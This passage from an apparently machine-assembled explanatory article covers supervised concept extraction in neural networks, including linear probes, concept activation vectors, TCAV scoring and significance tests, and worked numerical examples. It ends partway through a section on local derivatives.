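# Supervised concept extraction: finding human-chosen concepts in neural networks with labelled examples

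## Concepts, activations and labelled examples

Supervised concept extraction is a family of methods for finding where a trained neural network represents a concept that a person has chosen in advance. The person collects inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, runs both sets through the network, and uses a simple classifier or a difference of averages to find what separates the two sets inside the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version for image classifiers, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For language models, the approach is usually called linear probing. In this field, a concept is a property of inputs that a person can name and label. The running examples here are "striped", a property of photographs, and "in French", a property of text.

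### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before it, computes weighted sums using weights learned in training, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The first list encodes the input, and the last is the output, such as a score for each class of image or each possible next word. The lists in between are called activations. If a layer computes m numbers, its activations for each input are a point in m-dimensional space. Supervised concept extraction methods use this point to represent the input, whether it is a photograph or a passage of text.

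The activations in an image classifier keep some of the picture's layout. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last block of layers computes a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Kim and colleagues turn such a grid into one vector by listing all its entries, which here would make 100,352 numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, instead pooled each of the 2,048 channels over the grid. This gives a much shorter vector but loses where in the picture something is, which hardly matters for the concept "striped".

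A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Harvard" without a space before it becomes "Har" and "vard", to take an example from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Attention modules move information from one token to another, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately. Leaving out attention and a normalising step, layer ℓ changes the residual stream h of a token as follows:

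h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + W₂ · σ(W₁ · h(ℓ−1) + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights and σ is the nonlinear function. The outputs of σ are the MLP neurons. An analyst can look for a concept in the residual stream or among the neurons, at any layer. The concept "in French" applies to a whole passage, but activations belong to single tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues average the activations over the passage. After averaging, a neuron that responds to French nouns looks much like one that responds to French in general.

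The standard tool for reading a concept from an activation vector a is a linear classifier. It multiplies each entry of a by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and classifies the concept as present if the total, w·a + b, is above zero. The points where the total is zero form a plane, and the weight vector w is perpendicular to it, so training the classifier produces a direction in activation space as well as a rule for sorting inputs. A linear classifier (or regression) trained on the activations of a frozen model is called a linear probe. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the concept itself from other information in the layer.

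### Examples in place of a definition

In TCAV, the analyst defines a concept such as "striped" by gathering photographs of striped objects as positive examples and random photographs as negative ones. Some of the concept sets that Kim and colleagues used held only 30 images from a search engine. The concept need not be among the classes the network was built to recognise, so one can ask about stripes in a network whose only outputs are names of animals and objects.

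The analyst has to supply a concept, positive examples, negative examples and a layer. It is easy to overlook how much the negative examples affect what the probe detects. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe is trained to detect "is a politician". If the dataset contains only names of politicians and of other people, the probe may respond to anything political, such as the name of a party. If the negative examples are random words, it may detect only "is a person". The procedure returns a direction for any set of examples, and Kim and colleagues warn that even randomly chosen images yield one.

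### Scoring a probe

A probe must be tested on labelled examples that were left out of its training data. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 passages, 100 of them in French.

| | Classified as French | Classified as not French |
|---|---|---|
| French passages (100) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Other passages (900) | 30 false positives | 870 true negatives |

The probe classifies 960 passages correctly, an accuracy of 96%, but a rule that always answered "not French" would reach 90%. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of passages classified as French that are French, 90 out of 120, or 0.75. Recall is the share of French passages that the probe classifies as French, 90 out of 100, or 0.90. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.82 here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

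Comparing precision and recall also helps identify what a probe has found. For a probe trained to detect French, high recall with low precision suggests it has found something broader, perhaps any Romance language, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as French nouns.

All these figures depend on the threshold above which the probe classifies a passage as French, but AUC does not. There are 90,000 ways to pair a French passage with one of the others, and AUC is the share of these pairs in which the French passage gets the higher score; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC also doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, which can make a probe look better than it is. With 9,000 other passages instead of 900 and the same error rate, the false positives rise to 300 and precision drops to 0.23, while recall and AUC stay the same.

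### Directions and superposition

A linear probe can succeed only where a layer stores the concept in a form that a weighted sum of activations can detect. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks store concepts this way, as directions in activation space. Its current popularity goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Under this hypothesis, if concepts with directions W₁, W₂ and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The hypothesis concerns only how a layer stores a concept; the network may still need many nonlinear steps to work out from pixels whether a picture has stripes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the matching statement about probes for the concept "in French": the logarithm of the odds that the output is French is a linear function of the activations.

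Elhage and colleagues expect this because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums. A neuron there can therefore select a linearly stored concept in one step, while a concept stored in any other format would take several layers to unpack.

However, the linear representation hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts have directions is well supported but almost impossible to refute, because any concept without a direction can be treated as an exception. They therefore recommend claiming linearity only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. One of their cases, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, shows how much the result can depend on the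 choice of concept. Linear probes were 62 to 75% accurate at distinguishing white discs from black, but 99% accurate at distinguishing "my" discs from "yours". So when a probe fails, the network may still represent the information under a description the analyst did not consider.

If a concept has a direction, that direction may not align with a single neuron. An m-dimensional space can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives exponential growth even when a linear operation must be able to read out each feature. In superposition, a layer uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

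Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and as −0.81 along the two far ones. A nonlinear function can remove the negative readings, and the positive ones do little harm as long as features seldom occur together.

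This makes single neurons hard to interpret. A neuron is one axis of the space, and an axis drawn through the pentagon picks up a share of several features, so a high value could come from more than one of them. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons in real language models. For example, three neurons each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but their sum picks out "social security" almost perfectly. It is less certain that superposition is the general cause. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and they point to work in which neurons respond to several features even though the network has enough neurons for all of them. Either way, a weighted combination of neurons is a better place to look for a named concept than any one neuron.

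### Naming first or finding first

Supervised methods start with a named concept and search for its direction, whereas unsupervised methods find directions before anyone names them. The main unsupervised example is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained without concept labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. People or other models then try to describe each direction from the inputs that activate it.

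When analysts choose the concept in advance, the result bears on their question, and they can score it against labelled examples. But they will miss any concept that nobody thought to label. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, relies on some chemical structure that people do not yet understand. Nobody could collect positive examples of that structure. Barez and colleagues think that discovery methods may suit safety work better than methods that need a list of concepts first, because the worry in safety work is often a failure nobody foresaw.

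### Origins

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that a language model learns for the words in its vocabulary. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) noticed that word pairs in the same relation differ by nearly the same vector, so that "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" lands close to "Queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies, their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, where guessing would succeed in a small fraction of one per cent of cases. Accuracy varies between tests. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a later set of embeddings, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. From about 2015, researchers in language processing were training classifiers on the inner layers of networks to predict grammatical properties. Alain and Bengio trained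 linear probes at every depth of an image classifier and compared them to thermometers, because they measure the network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, the error of a probe for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. They added that a probe could be trained on any labels, and so could test for whatever factor the researcher cared about.

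To test for many visual concepts, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged existing collections of labelled images into Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, scenes, 11 colours and 47 textures. For each unit in a layer, the method marks the image regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the regions labelled for each concept. The unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 4% of the combined area. Randomly rotating the activation space reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, although a rotation destroys no information and a linear probe could do as well as before. Individual units in that network therefore matched concepts more often than random directions did, but a search limited to single units can miss a concept spread over several, and it can't find concepts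 that Broden doesn't label. TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, removes both restrictions by learning a direction across the whole layer from any examples the user provides. It then measures whether a small step along that direction raises the score of a class such as "zebra".

### Readable, used, rightly named

Once an analyst has a direction for "striped" or "in French", three questions remain, and they call for different evidence.

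A good score on new examples shows that the concept can be read from the activations, at least for inputs like those in the test. This is a modest finding, because a probe can score well even on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small digit classifier before training, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

A layer can carry information that later layers don't use, so finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the formation of a representation, between input and activations, from its use, between activations and output. A probe gives evidence only about formation. Evidence of use has to come from how the activations affect the output, and the most direct test is to change the activations and see how the output changes.

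The label may not accurately name what the analyst found. If every negative example for "in French" is in English, a direction for "not in English" separates the two sets just as well, and the F1 score doesn't distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find neurons for the names of particular kinds of athletes, but these neurons responded to almost anything about the sport, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada. Intervening on the model does not by itself expose such a mistake, because removing a "not in English" direction could also damage the model's French.

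## How labelled examples are turned into a direction

To find a direction for "in French", an analyst runs every passage of the probe dataset through the frozen model, records the activations at one layer and reduces them to one vector per passage. With n passages and m numbers per vector, this gives a table of n rows and m columns, plus a column of labels. The analyst then fits a direction to the table using ordinary statistical methods, holding out some rows for testing.

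Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, followed this procedure for three concepts in financial text: environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. They used four language models and 2,000 expert-labelled sentences per concept. They placed each sentence inside a prompt that usually defined the concept, pooled the activations over tokens, and fitted a separate linear probe at every layer except the earliest. They then used logistic regression to combine the probes' scores into one.

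A two-stage fit like this can easily leak test data into training. Hazenoot and colleagues therefore split the sentences into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They split the other four parts again, so that the combining step learned only from scores on sentences that had not been used to train the layer probes. Without this inner split, an overfitted probe would score very well on its own training sentences, and its layer would get too much weight.

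The best probes were 95.1% accurate for environmental, 92.2% for social and 86.4% for governance sentences, 0.6 to 3.3 points below models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. These figures are slightly inflated, because the team chose the prompts partly by accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences, and changing the prompt changed a last-token probe's accuracy by 3 to 5 points. For governance, a classifier that used only word and word-pair frequencies reached 85.6%, so the activations added little.

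### Fitting the direction

Let μ₊ be the average activation vector of the positive examples, μ₋ that of the negative examples, and Δ = μ₊ − μ₋. The simplest concept direction is the difference in means, v = Δ. It has no settings to tune and does not account for how much the activations vary within each group.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does take account of this. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, an m by m table that records how much each coordinate varies among examples with the same label, and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The direction is

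w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

Logistic regression skips the means and covariances and models the probability of the label directly. For an activation vector a, it sets

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

and chooses w and b to minimise −Σᵢ [tᵢ log p(aᵢ) + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − p(aᵢ))], where tᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and the sum runs over the examples. The usual choice for CAVs, according to Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, is a linear support vector machine. It looks for the plane with the widest margin between the two groups, so examples far from the plane on the correct side have no influence on it.

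If the activations in both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ, the logarithm of the odds that an example with activation a is positive equals Δ·Σ⁻¹a plus a constant, where Δ is the difference in means. Logistic regression assumes this form, so with enough examples it converges on the LDA direction. Both agree with the difference in means only if ΣΔ is a multiple of Δ, which holds, for example, when all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the variances are unequal, the directions can differ even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. For example, if Δ = (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 4, LDA gives (1, 0.25), because it gives less weight to the noisier coordinate.

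In practice m often runs to thousands and the examples may be fewer than that. Σ then has no inverse, and many different planes separate the training examples perfectly. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. In LDA this amounts to adding a constant λ to every variance:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, gives directions of the same form. As λ grows, Σ matters less and less, and w turns towards Δ. The penalty is therefore more than a technical detail, since it moves the result along a path from the LDA direction to the difference in means.

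### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates. The group means differ by Δ = (1, 0), so the concept changes only the first coordinate. Each coordinate has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For example, the first coordinate might respond to both stripes and a photograph's contrast, while the second responds only to contrast.

When w scores a random positive and a random negative example, the difference between the two scores has mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because each example contributes wᵀΣw. For Gaussian activations, the chance that this difference is above zero, which is the AUC, is

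AUC(w) = Φ( w·Δ / √(2wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Only the direction of w matters, so we can write w = (1, c). Then w·Δ = 1 for every c, and the variance wᵀΣw is 1 + 1.6c + c². The best classifier has the smallest variance, which is 0.36 at c = −0.8. The LDA formula gives the same direction, since Σ⁻¹Δ = (1, −0.8)/0.36. This direction is about 39 degrees from the difference in means.

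| Direction | w | w·Δ | wᵀΣw | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate alone | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| LDA with penalty λ = 1 | (1, −0.4) | 1 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| LDA | (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) proves that under these assumptions no classifier, linear or not, can have a higher AUC than the LDA direction.

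The second coordinate, the contrast reading, can't detect stripes by itself, but the best classifier gives it a weight of −0.8 because it measures the noise in the first coordinate. Subtracting 0.8 times this reading from the first coordinate removes most of the variation unrelated to stripes. A good detector can therefore give a large weight to a coordinate that the concept doesn't affect.

This matters when someone uses w for anything other than detection. Suppose the network's score for some class depends only on the second coordinate and increases with it. A small step along the difference in means leaves the score unchanged, which is correct because stripes don't affect it. A step along (1, −0.8) lowers the score, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the score for that class.

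### Classifier weights and signal patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers did. They train linear classifiers on brain recordings and often take a large weight as a sign that a sensor picks up the process under study. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that a sensor without the signal can have a large weight, and a sensor with the signal can have a small one. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the weights are 1 and −1, although the second sensor records none of the signal. In another example, the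 sensor without the signal gets twice the weight of the one that has it.

A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from the data, and a pattern is a set of values for how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In neural networks, the filter gives the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation, while the pattern gives the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026).

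Multiplying any linear filter for a single signal by the covariance of the data converts the filter into its pattern. In the worked example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Using the covariance of the two groups together changes the length of this vector but not its direction. Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and a known pattern. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, and a penalty on squared weights raised this to 0.76. After conversion, the correlation was at least 0.96 for all the classifiers. The weights also varied much more from one dataset to the next than the patterns did.

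Pahde and colleagues applied the argument to CAVs. Their pattern-based CAV is the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label, and they prove that with yes-or-no labels it equals the difference in means. To compare it with classifier weights, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, and on three datasets, the difference in means was closer to the true direction, while the support vector machine separated the examples better. This test somewhat favours the difference in means, since the average change over a set of pairs is itself a difference in means. The result still shows that, in real networks as well as in two dimensions,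 the direction that separates the examples better may not be the one closer to the true direction.

The choice of method affected the results of retraining networks to stop relying on the timestamp. This retraining penalises the output's sensitivity to steps along the CAV, so it can work only if the CAV points in the right direction. In VGG16, an attribution method originally assigned 62% of the image's relevance to the timestamp region. That share was still at least 54% after retraining with classifier-based CAVs, but fell to 26% with the difference in means. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the choice made hardly any difference. The share started at 30% and ended between 28% and 30% with every method.

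A pattern also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the groups. If most of the striped photographs show animals and most of the others don't, the difference in means contains "animal" as well as "striped". Haufe and colleagues concede that patterns cannot separate processes that occur together. They claim only that a pattern gives no weight to channels that are statistically unrelated to the signal, while a filter may.

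Which direction to use therefore depends on the purpose. Pahde and colleagues accept that classifier weights may be better for deciding whether an input has the concept. On this argument, the pattern is better for measuring the effect of a step along the concept or for erasing the concept from the activations.

### Layer, position and token

The analyst makes several choices when building the table of activations, including which layer to take them from. Simple properties such as colour tend to be available in early layers and more abstract ones nearer the output, so the best layer depends on the concept. Analysts often try every layer and keep the one with the best score on validation data, a set of labelled examples separate from the training and test data. Hazenoot and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by combining the layers.

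Directions from different layers are not interchangeable, even when they are for the same concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call two CAVs consistent if adding the first at an earlier layer always has the same result as adding the second at a later one. Nonlinear functions between the layers prevent this. If a neuron sets negative inputs to zero, raising its input by 1 changes nothing when the input was −3, but raises the output by 1 when the input was 2. Adding a CAV at the earlier layer therefore has different effects on different images, and no fixed vector at the later layer can match them all. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers rather than treating one as representative of the network.

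In image classifiers, the analyst also chooses between flattening and pooling the grid of positions. Flattening gives each position its own weights, so a probe dataset with stripes only on the left of each picture can produce a CAV for "stripes on the left", as Nicolson and colleagues showed. This is a problem if the analyst wanted stripes in general, but it can help test whether a network responds to a concept the same way wherever it appears.

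For text, the corresponding decision is how to reduce many tokens to one vector or score. Common choices are the last token, the average over tokens, and the maximum. In most current language models, only the last token can draw on the whole passage. Hazenoot and colleagues found that the last token worked best for environmental sentences and the maximum for social and governance ones. Their prompts asked about the concept and ended where the model would begin its answer, which probably helped the last token.

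Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found a much clearer difference when they scored each token separately. They computed the dot product of each token's activation with a concept direction, then either picked one token's score or combined all the scores. (Image models of this kind treat each patch of a picture as a token.) The table gives F1 on test data for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which handles both images and text, using directions from linear classifiers.

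| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Average | Summary token | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring token did best on every dataset, and the last token was no better than a random one on most of them. This is because, even in the layers with the clearest separation, only about 40% of the tokens that annotators marked as part of a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from inputs without it, but most images with the concept contained at least one that did. Detection was usually best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10% of marked tokens passed.

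Averaging over tokens can fail when few of them carry the concept. If only one token in a 100-token passage does, the average moves by a hundredth of that token's shift, while noise that is independent across tokens shrinks only tenfold. The signal-to-noise ratio is then roughly ten times lower than in the single token. Averaging does much less harm for a property of the whole passage, such as "in French", because nearly every token carries some evidence of it.

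Goldberg and colleagues attribute the few very high scores to attention. They analyse an attention module that detects a concept direction and writes its result along the same direction. In their model, each application of the module widens the gaps between token scores, and the gaps at the top widen fastest when a few tokens already stand out. They found modules with this alignment for every concept they studied, and disabling these modules reduced the gaps more than disabling random modules. The theory does not explain why some tokens stand out in the first place.

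The two studies use "maximum" for different operations. Goldberg and colleagues project each token onto the direction and take the highest score. Max pooling, as in the ESG study, ordinarily takes the largest value of each coordinate before fitting the probe, and those values may come from different tokens. Averaging the tokens before or after projection gives the same score.

### Quantities, regions and curves

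Some concepts come in degrees, such as the age of a patient or the share of a text that concerns the environment. If the labels y are numbers, linear regression replaces the classifier, and the distinction between filters and patterns carries over. With Cov(a, y) for the covariance of each coordinate with the label, and Σₐ for the covariance of all the activations,

filter: w = Σₐ⁻¹ Cov(a, y)
pattern: v = Cov(a, y) / Var(y).

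The pattern gives the average change in each coordinate per unit of y.

Analysts often have only yes-or-no labels but would like to read the probe's score as a quantity. Training does not guarantee that they can, because the probe is trained only to separate the two groups. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this by assembling ten-sentence paragraphs with k sentences about the concept and checking whether the score rose with k. Across models and concepts, the rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 with average pooling, and between 0.61 and 0.89 with whichever pooling method had given the best validation accuracy. The best setting for detecting a concept may therefore not be the best for measuring how much of it there is. The test is fairly easy for average pooling, because an average over tokens reflects the proportion of sentences about the concept. It also does not show whether the scores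 would match human judgements of degree, for which no ESG dataset yet has labels.

A concept can also occupy a region that no plane separates from the rest. Suppose the concept is stripes, and in some layer photographs of zebras cluster around (1, 0), deckchairs around (−1, 0), and things without stripes around (0, 0). The difference in means is zero if the two striped clusters are equally large, and any direction that gives zebras a high score gives deckchairs a low one. A classifier with a curved boundary could separate the striped photographs from the others. Crabbé and van der Schaar represent concepts as regions of activation space for such cases, an approach Nicolson and colleagues mention as an alternative to CAVs. The analyst can still find the small change that would raise the classifier's score most at a given point, but that change differs from point to point, so a region has no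 single direction to step along.

The recursive feature machine, the other method in the ESG study, falls between these options. It trains a nonlinear predictor, computes how the prediction changes with each coordinate at each example, and extracts the few directions along which the prediction changes most overall. On the same training and test sentences, a linear probe was more accurate than the leading direction in all twelve combinations of model and concept, by 4.3 points on average, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. Averaging the scores of five directions was usually worse than using the leading one. This is evidence against using extra directions for these concepts, but not against nonlinear classifiers, because the method scores new sentences by their similarity to the directions, not with the nonlinear predictor.

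If a language model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a linear probe can separate Monday from the other days when the circle is clean enough. But no single direction can capture the order of the days, because Sunday has to lie next to Monday. Two regressions together can locate a day on the circle. With the days numbered k = 0 to 6, one predicts cos(2πk/7) and the other predicts sin(2πk/7).

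Curvature also limits how well any linear probe can do. Two opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are about 3.14 apart along the arc but only 2 apart in a straight line, and a linear probe depends on the straight-line distance. Hai and Li show that on a sphere of any radius R, the straight-line separation between two groups can't exceed 2R, however far apart they lie along the surface, so for a given amount of noise the AUC has a ceiling below 1. Their tests with nonlinear probes confirmed that the ceiling applies only to linear ones. A low score from a linear probe can therefore mean that the layer stores the concept on a curved surface. A nonlinear probe can check for this, but it may compute part of the concept itself.

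## Sensitivity tests on image classifiers: TCAV

TCAV, introduced by Kim and colleagues, tests whether the later layers of the network respond to the concept direction, which a probe's accuracy does not show. It takes a trained classifier, one of its layers, a class such as "zebra" and a concept such as "striped", and produces a number between 0 and 1.

### From a direction to a score

The analyst first trains a linear classifier on striped and random photographs, as described earlier. The CAV, v, is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1.

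The next step uses a separate set of images, photographs of zebras. For each one, the layers after the chosen layer turn the activation vector a into a raw score for every class, called a logit, which the network later converts into a probability. If h(a) is the logit for "zebra", the directional derivative is

S = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit changes with each activation. Its dot product with v is how fast the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. S is positive if a very small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit.

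The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Suppose S is 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.05 and 0.3 for five photographs. Four of the five values are positive, so the score is 0.8. The score would still be 0.8 if every value were ten times as large, so it can't distinguish a class that depends heavily on stripes from one that stripes barely affect.

Kim and colleagues use the sign because a share is easy to interpret for a whole class, and they mention that another measure could include the sizes. The average derivative, for example, would rise from 0.13 to 1.3. But it also depends on the scale of the layer's activations, which makes averages from different layers hard to compare.

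If the network computes only weighted sums after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image. All the derivatives then have the same sign, so the score for a single CAV is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

### Testing against chance

Since random images also yield a CAV, a score of 0.8 may mean nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh set of random photographs each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With two tests, as in their paper, a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

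This null hypothesis assumes that a meaningless direction raises the logit as often as it lowers it. For CAVs trained on two random sets, symmetry supports this assumption. Swapping the sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2 (provided no derivative is zero), so the scores average 0.5. This symmetry is lost when every run uses the same positive examples. Suppose the "concept" is 50 arbitrary photographs. Their average activation differs slightly, by chance, from that of photographs in general, and this difference affects all 500 CAVs. The mean score can then be slightly above or below 0.5, and 500 runs are enough to make a small difference statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 0.53 is 3.4 standard errors from 0.5 with 500 runs, but only 0.8 with 30.

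Later studies often compare the concept with random CAVs instead. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and others on pairs of random image sets. They compare the two mean scores using Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, and require a p-value below 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the concept's mean score equals that of random CAVs, which is usually close to 0.5. This test corrects for networks or layers where random CAVs tend to score above or below 0.5, but it does not solve the problem of the shared positive examples, because the random CAVs have no fixed positive set.

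*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) deals with that problem by drawing both new positive examples and new random ones in each of 20 runs. Both come from the same pool of skin images, so the CAV is less likely to pick up a difference between two image collections. The audit reports the mean score minus the mean score of the random CAVs, and corrects for testing seven concepts. However, its random CAVs all compare one fixed random set with other random sets, so an unusual fixed set could shift the whole baseline.

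### One concept against another

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have similar CAVs, and separate TCAV scores may not show which of them matters more to a class. Kim and colleagues therefore train a relative CAV, for example with photographs of brown hair as positive examples and photographs of black hair as negative ones. A positive derivative means that a step towards brown hair and away from black hair raises the logit. With more than two concepts, the negative examples can combine all the alternatives, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is "striped".

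A relative score depends on the alternatives the analyst picks. With two concepts, swapping the positive and negative examples reverses the CAV, so the two scores add up to 1 if no derivative is zero. One of them will nearly always be above 0.5, even if the class hardly depends on either concept. A high relative score for stripes against dots could mean that stripes raise the class's logit or that dots lower it.

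### GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV, mostly with relative CAVs, to all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3, two of Google's image classifiers.

Before computing scores, they checked what the CAVs had captured by sorting other images by their similarity to each CAV. When they sorted photographs of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. A CAV for "model women" ranked neckties worn by women highest. The CAVs were evidently related to their labels, but the "CEO" CAV also responded to the clothes that CEOs wear.

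Many of the scores agreed with common sense. "Striped" scored high for zebras, "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but the significance test rejected those CAVs. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

In the dumbbell test, which used only 30 photographs per concept, "arms" scored as more important than the other concepts. This fits an earlier finding that an image generated to activate a "dumbbell" neuron as strongly as possible included an arm holding the weight. The training photographs presumably often showed dumbbells in use, so the network learned to associate dumbbells with arms.

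The networks also responded to gender and race, although nobody had trained them on those categories. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which matched others' earlier finding. The effect of race grew stronger towards the output, while "striped" already influenced the zebra logit in earlier layers. These results are more informative than the fire engine result because they point to a possible fault in the training data. But photographs of women may also share hairstyles, clothes and settings, just as photographs of CEOs share suits. The score alone doesn't show which of these the apron logit responds to.

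Kim and colleagues also made deceptive images that the network classified as zebras with at least 99% confidence. Some started as random noise, and others were photographs of something else, changed too slightly for a person to notice. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras, so the logit can respond differently to concepts in two sets of images that receive the same confident label. The team suggested that unusual scores might help flag attacks but did not claim this would be a sufficient defence.

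### Diabetic retinopathy

The medical test used a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as small aneurysms or scars from laser treatment, and the team used these signs as concepts.

At level 4, the signs that doctors rely on had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. The scores diverged from doctors' practice at level 1, where a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 had a fairly high score. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with a known error of the network, which graded many level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

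This is the most practical result in the paper, because an expert could recognise the problem in her own terms. But it does not show that aneurysms caused the grading error. A high score for level 1 means only that a step towards "aneurysm" raises the level 1 logit, which by itself would push the network towards the correct grade. For aneurysms to cause the error, the same step would have to raise the level 2 logit by more, and the level 1 score does not measure that. Kim and colleagues did not retrain the network to see whether reducing its reliance on aneurysms improved the grades.

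### What a local derivative can show

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret the directional derivatives as showing whether the network uses the concept for its prediction. The derivatives provide evidence that accuracy can't provide, because they would be zero if the later layers ignored the direction. But they aren't enough to show that the network uses the concept, for several reasons.

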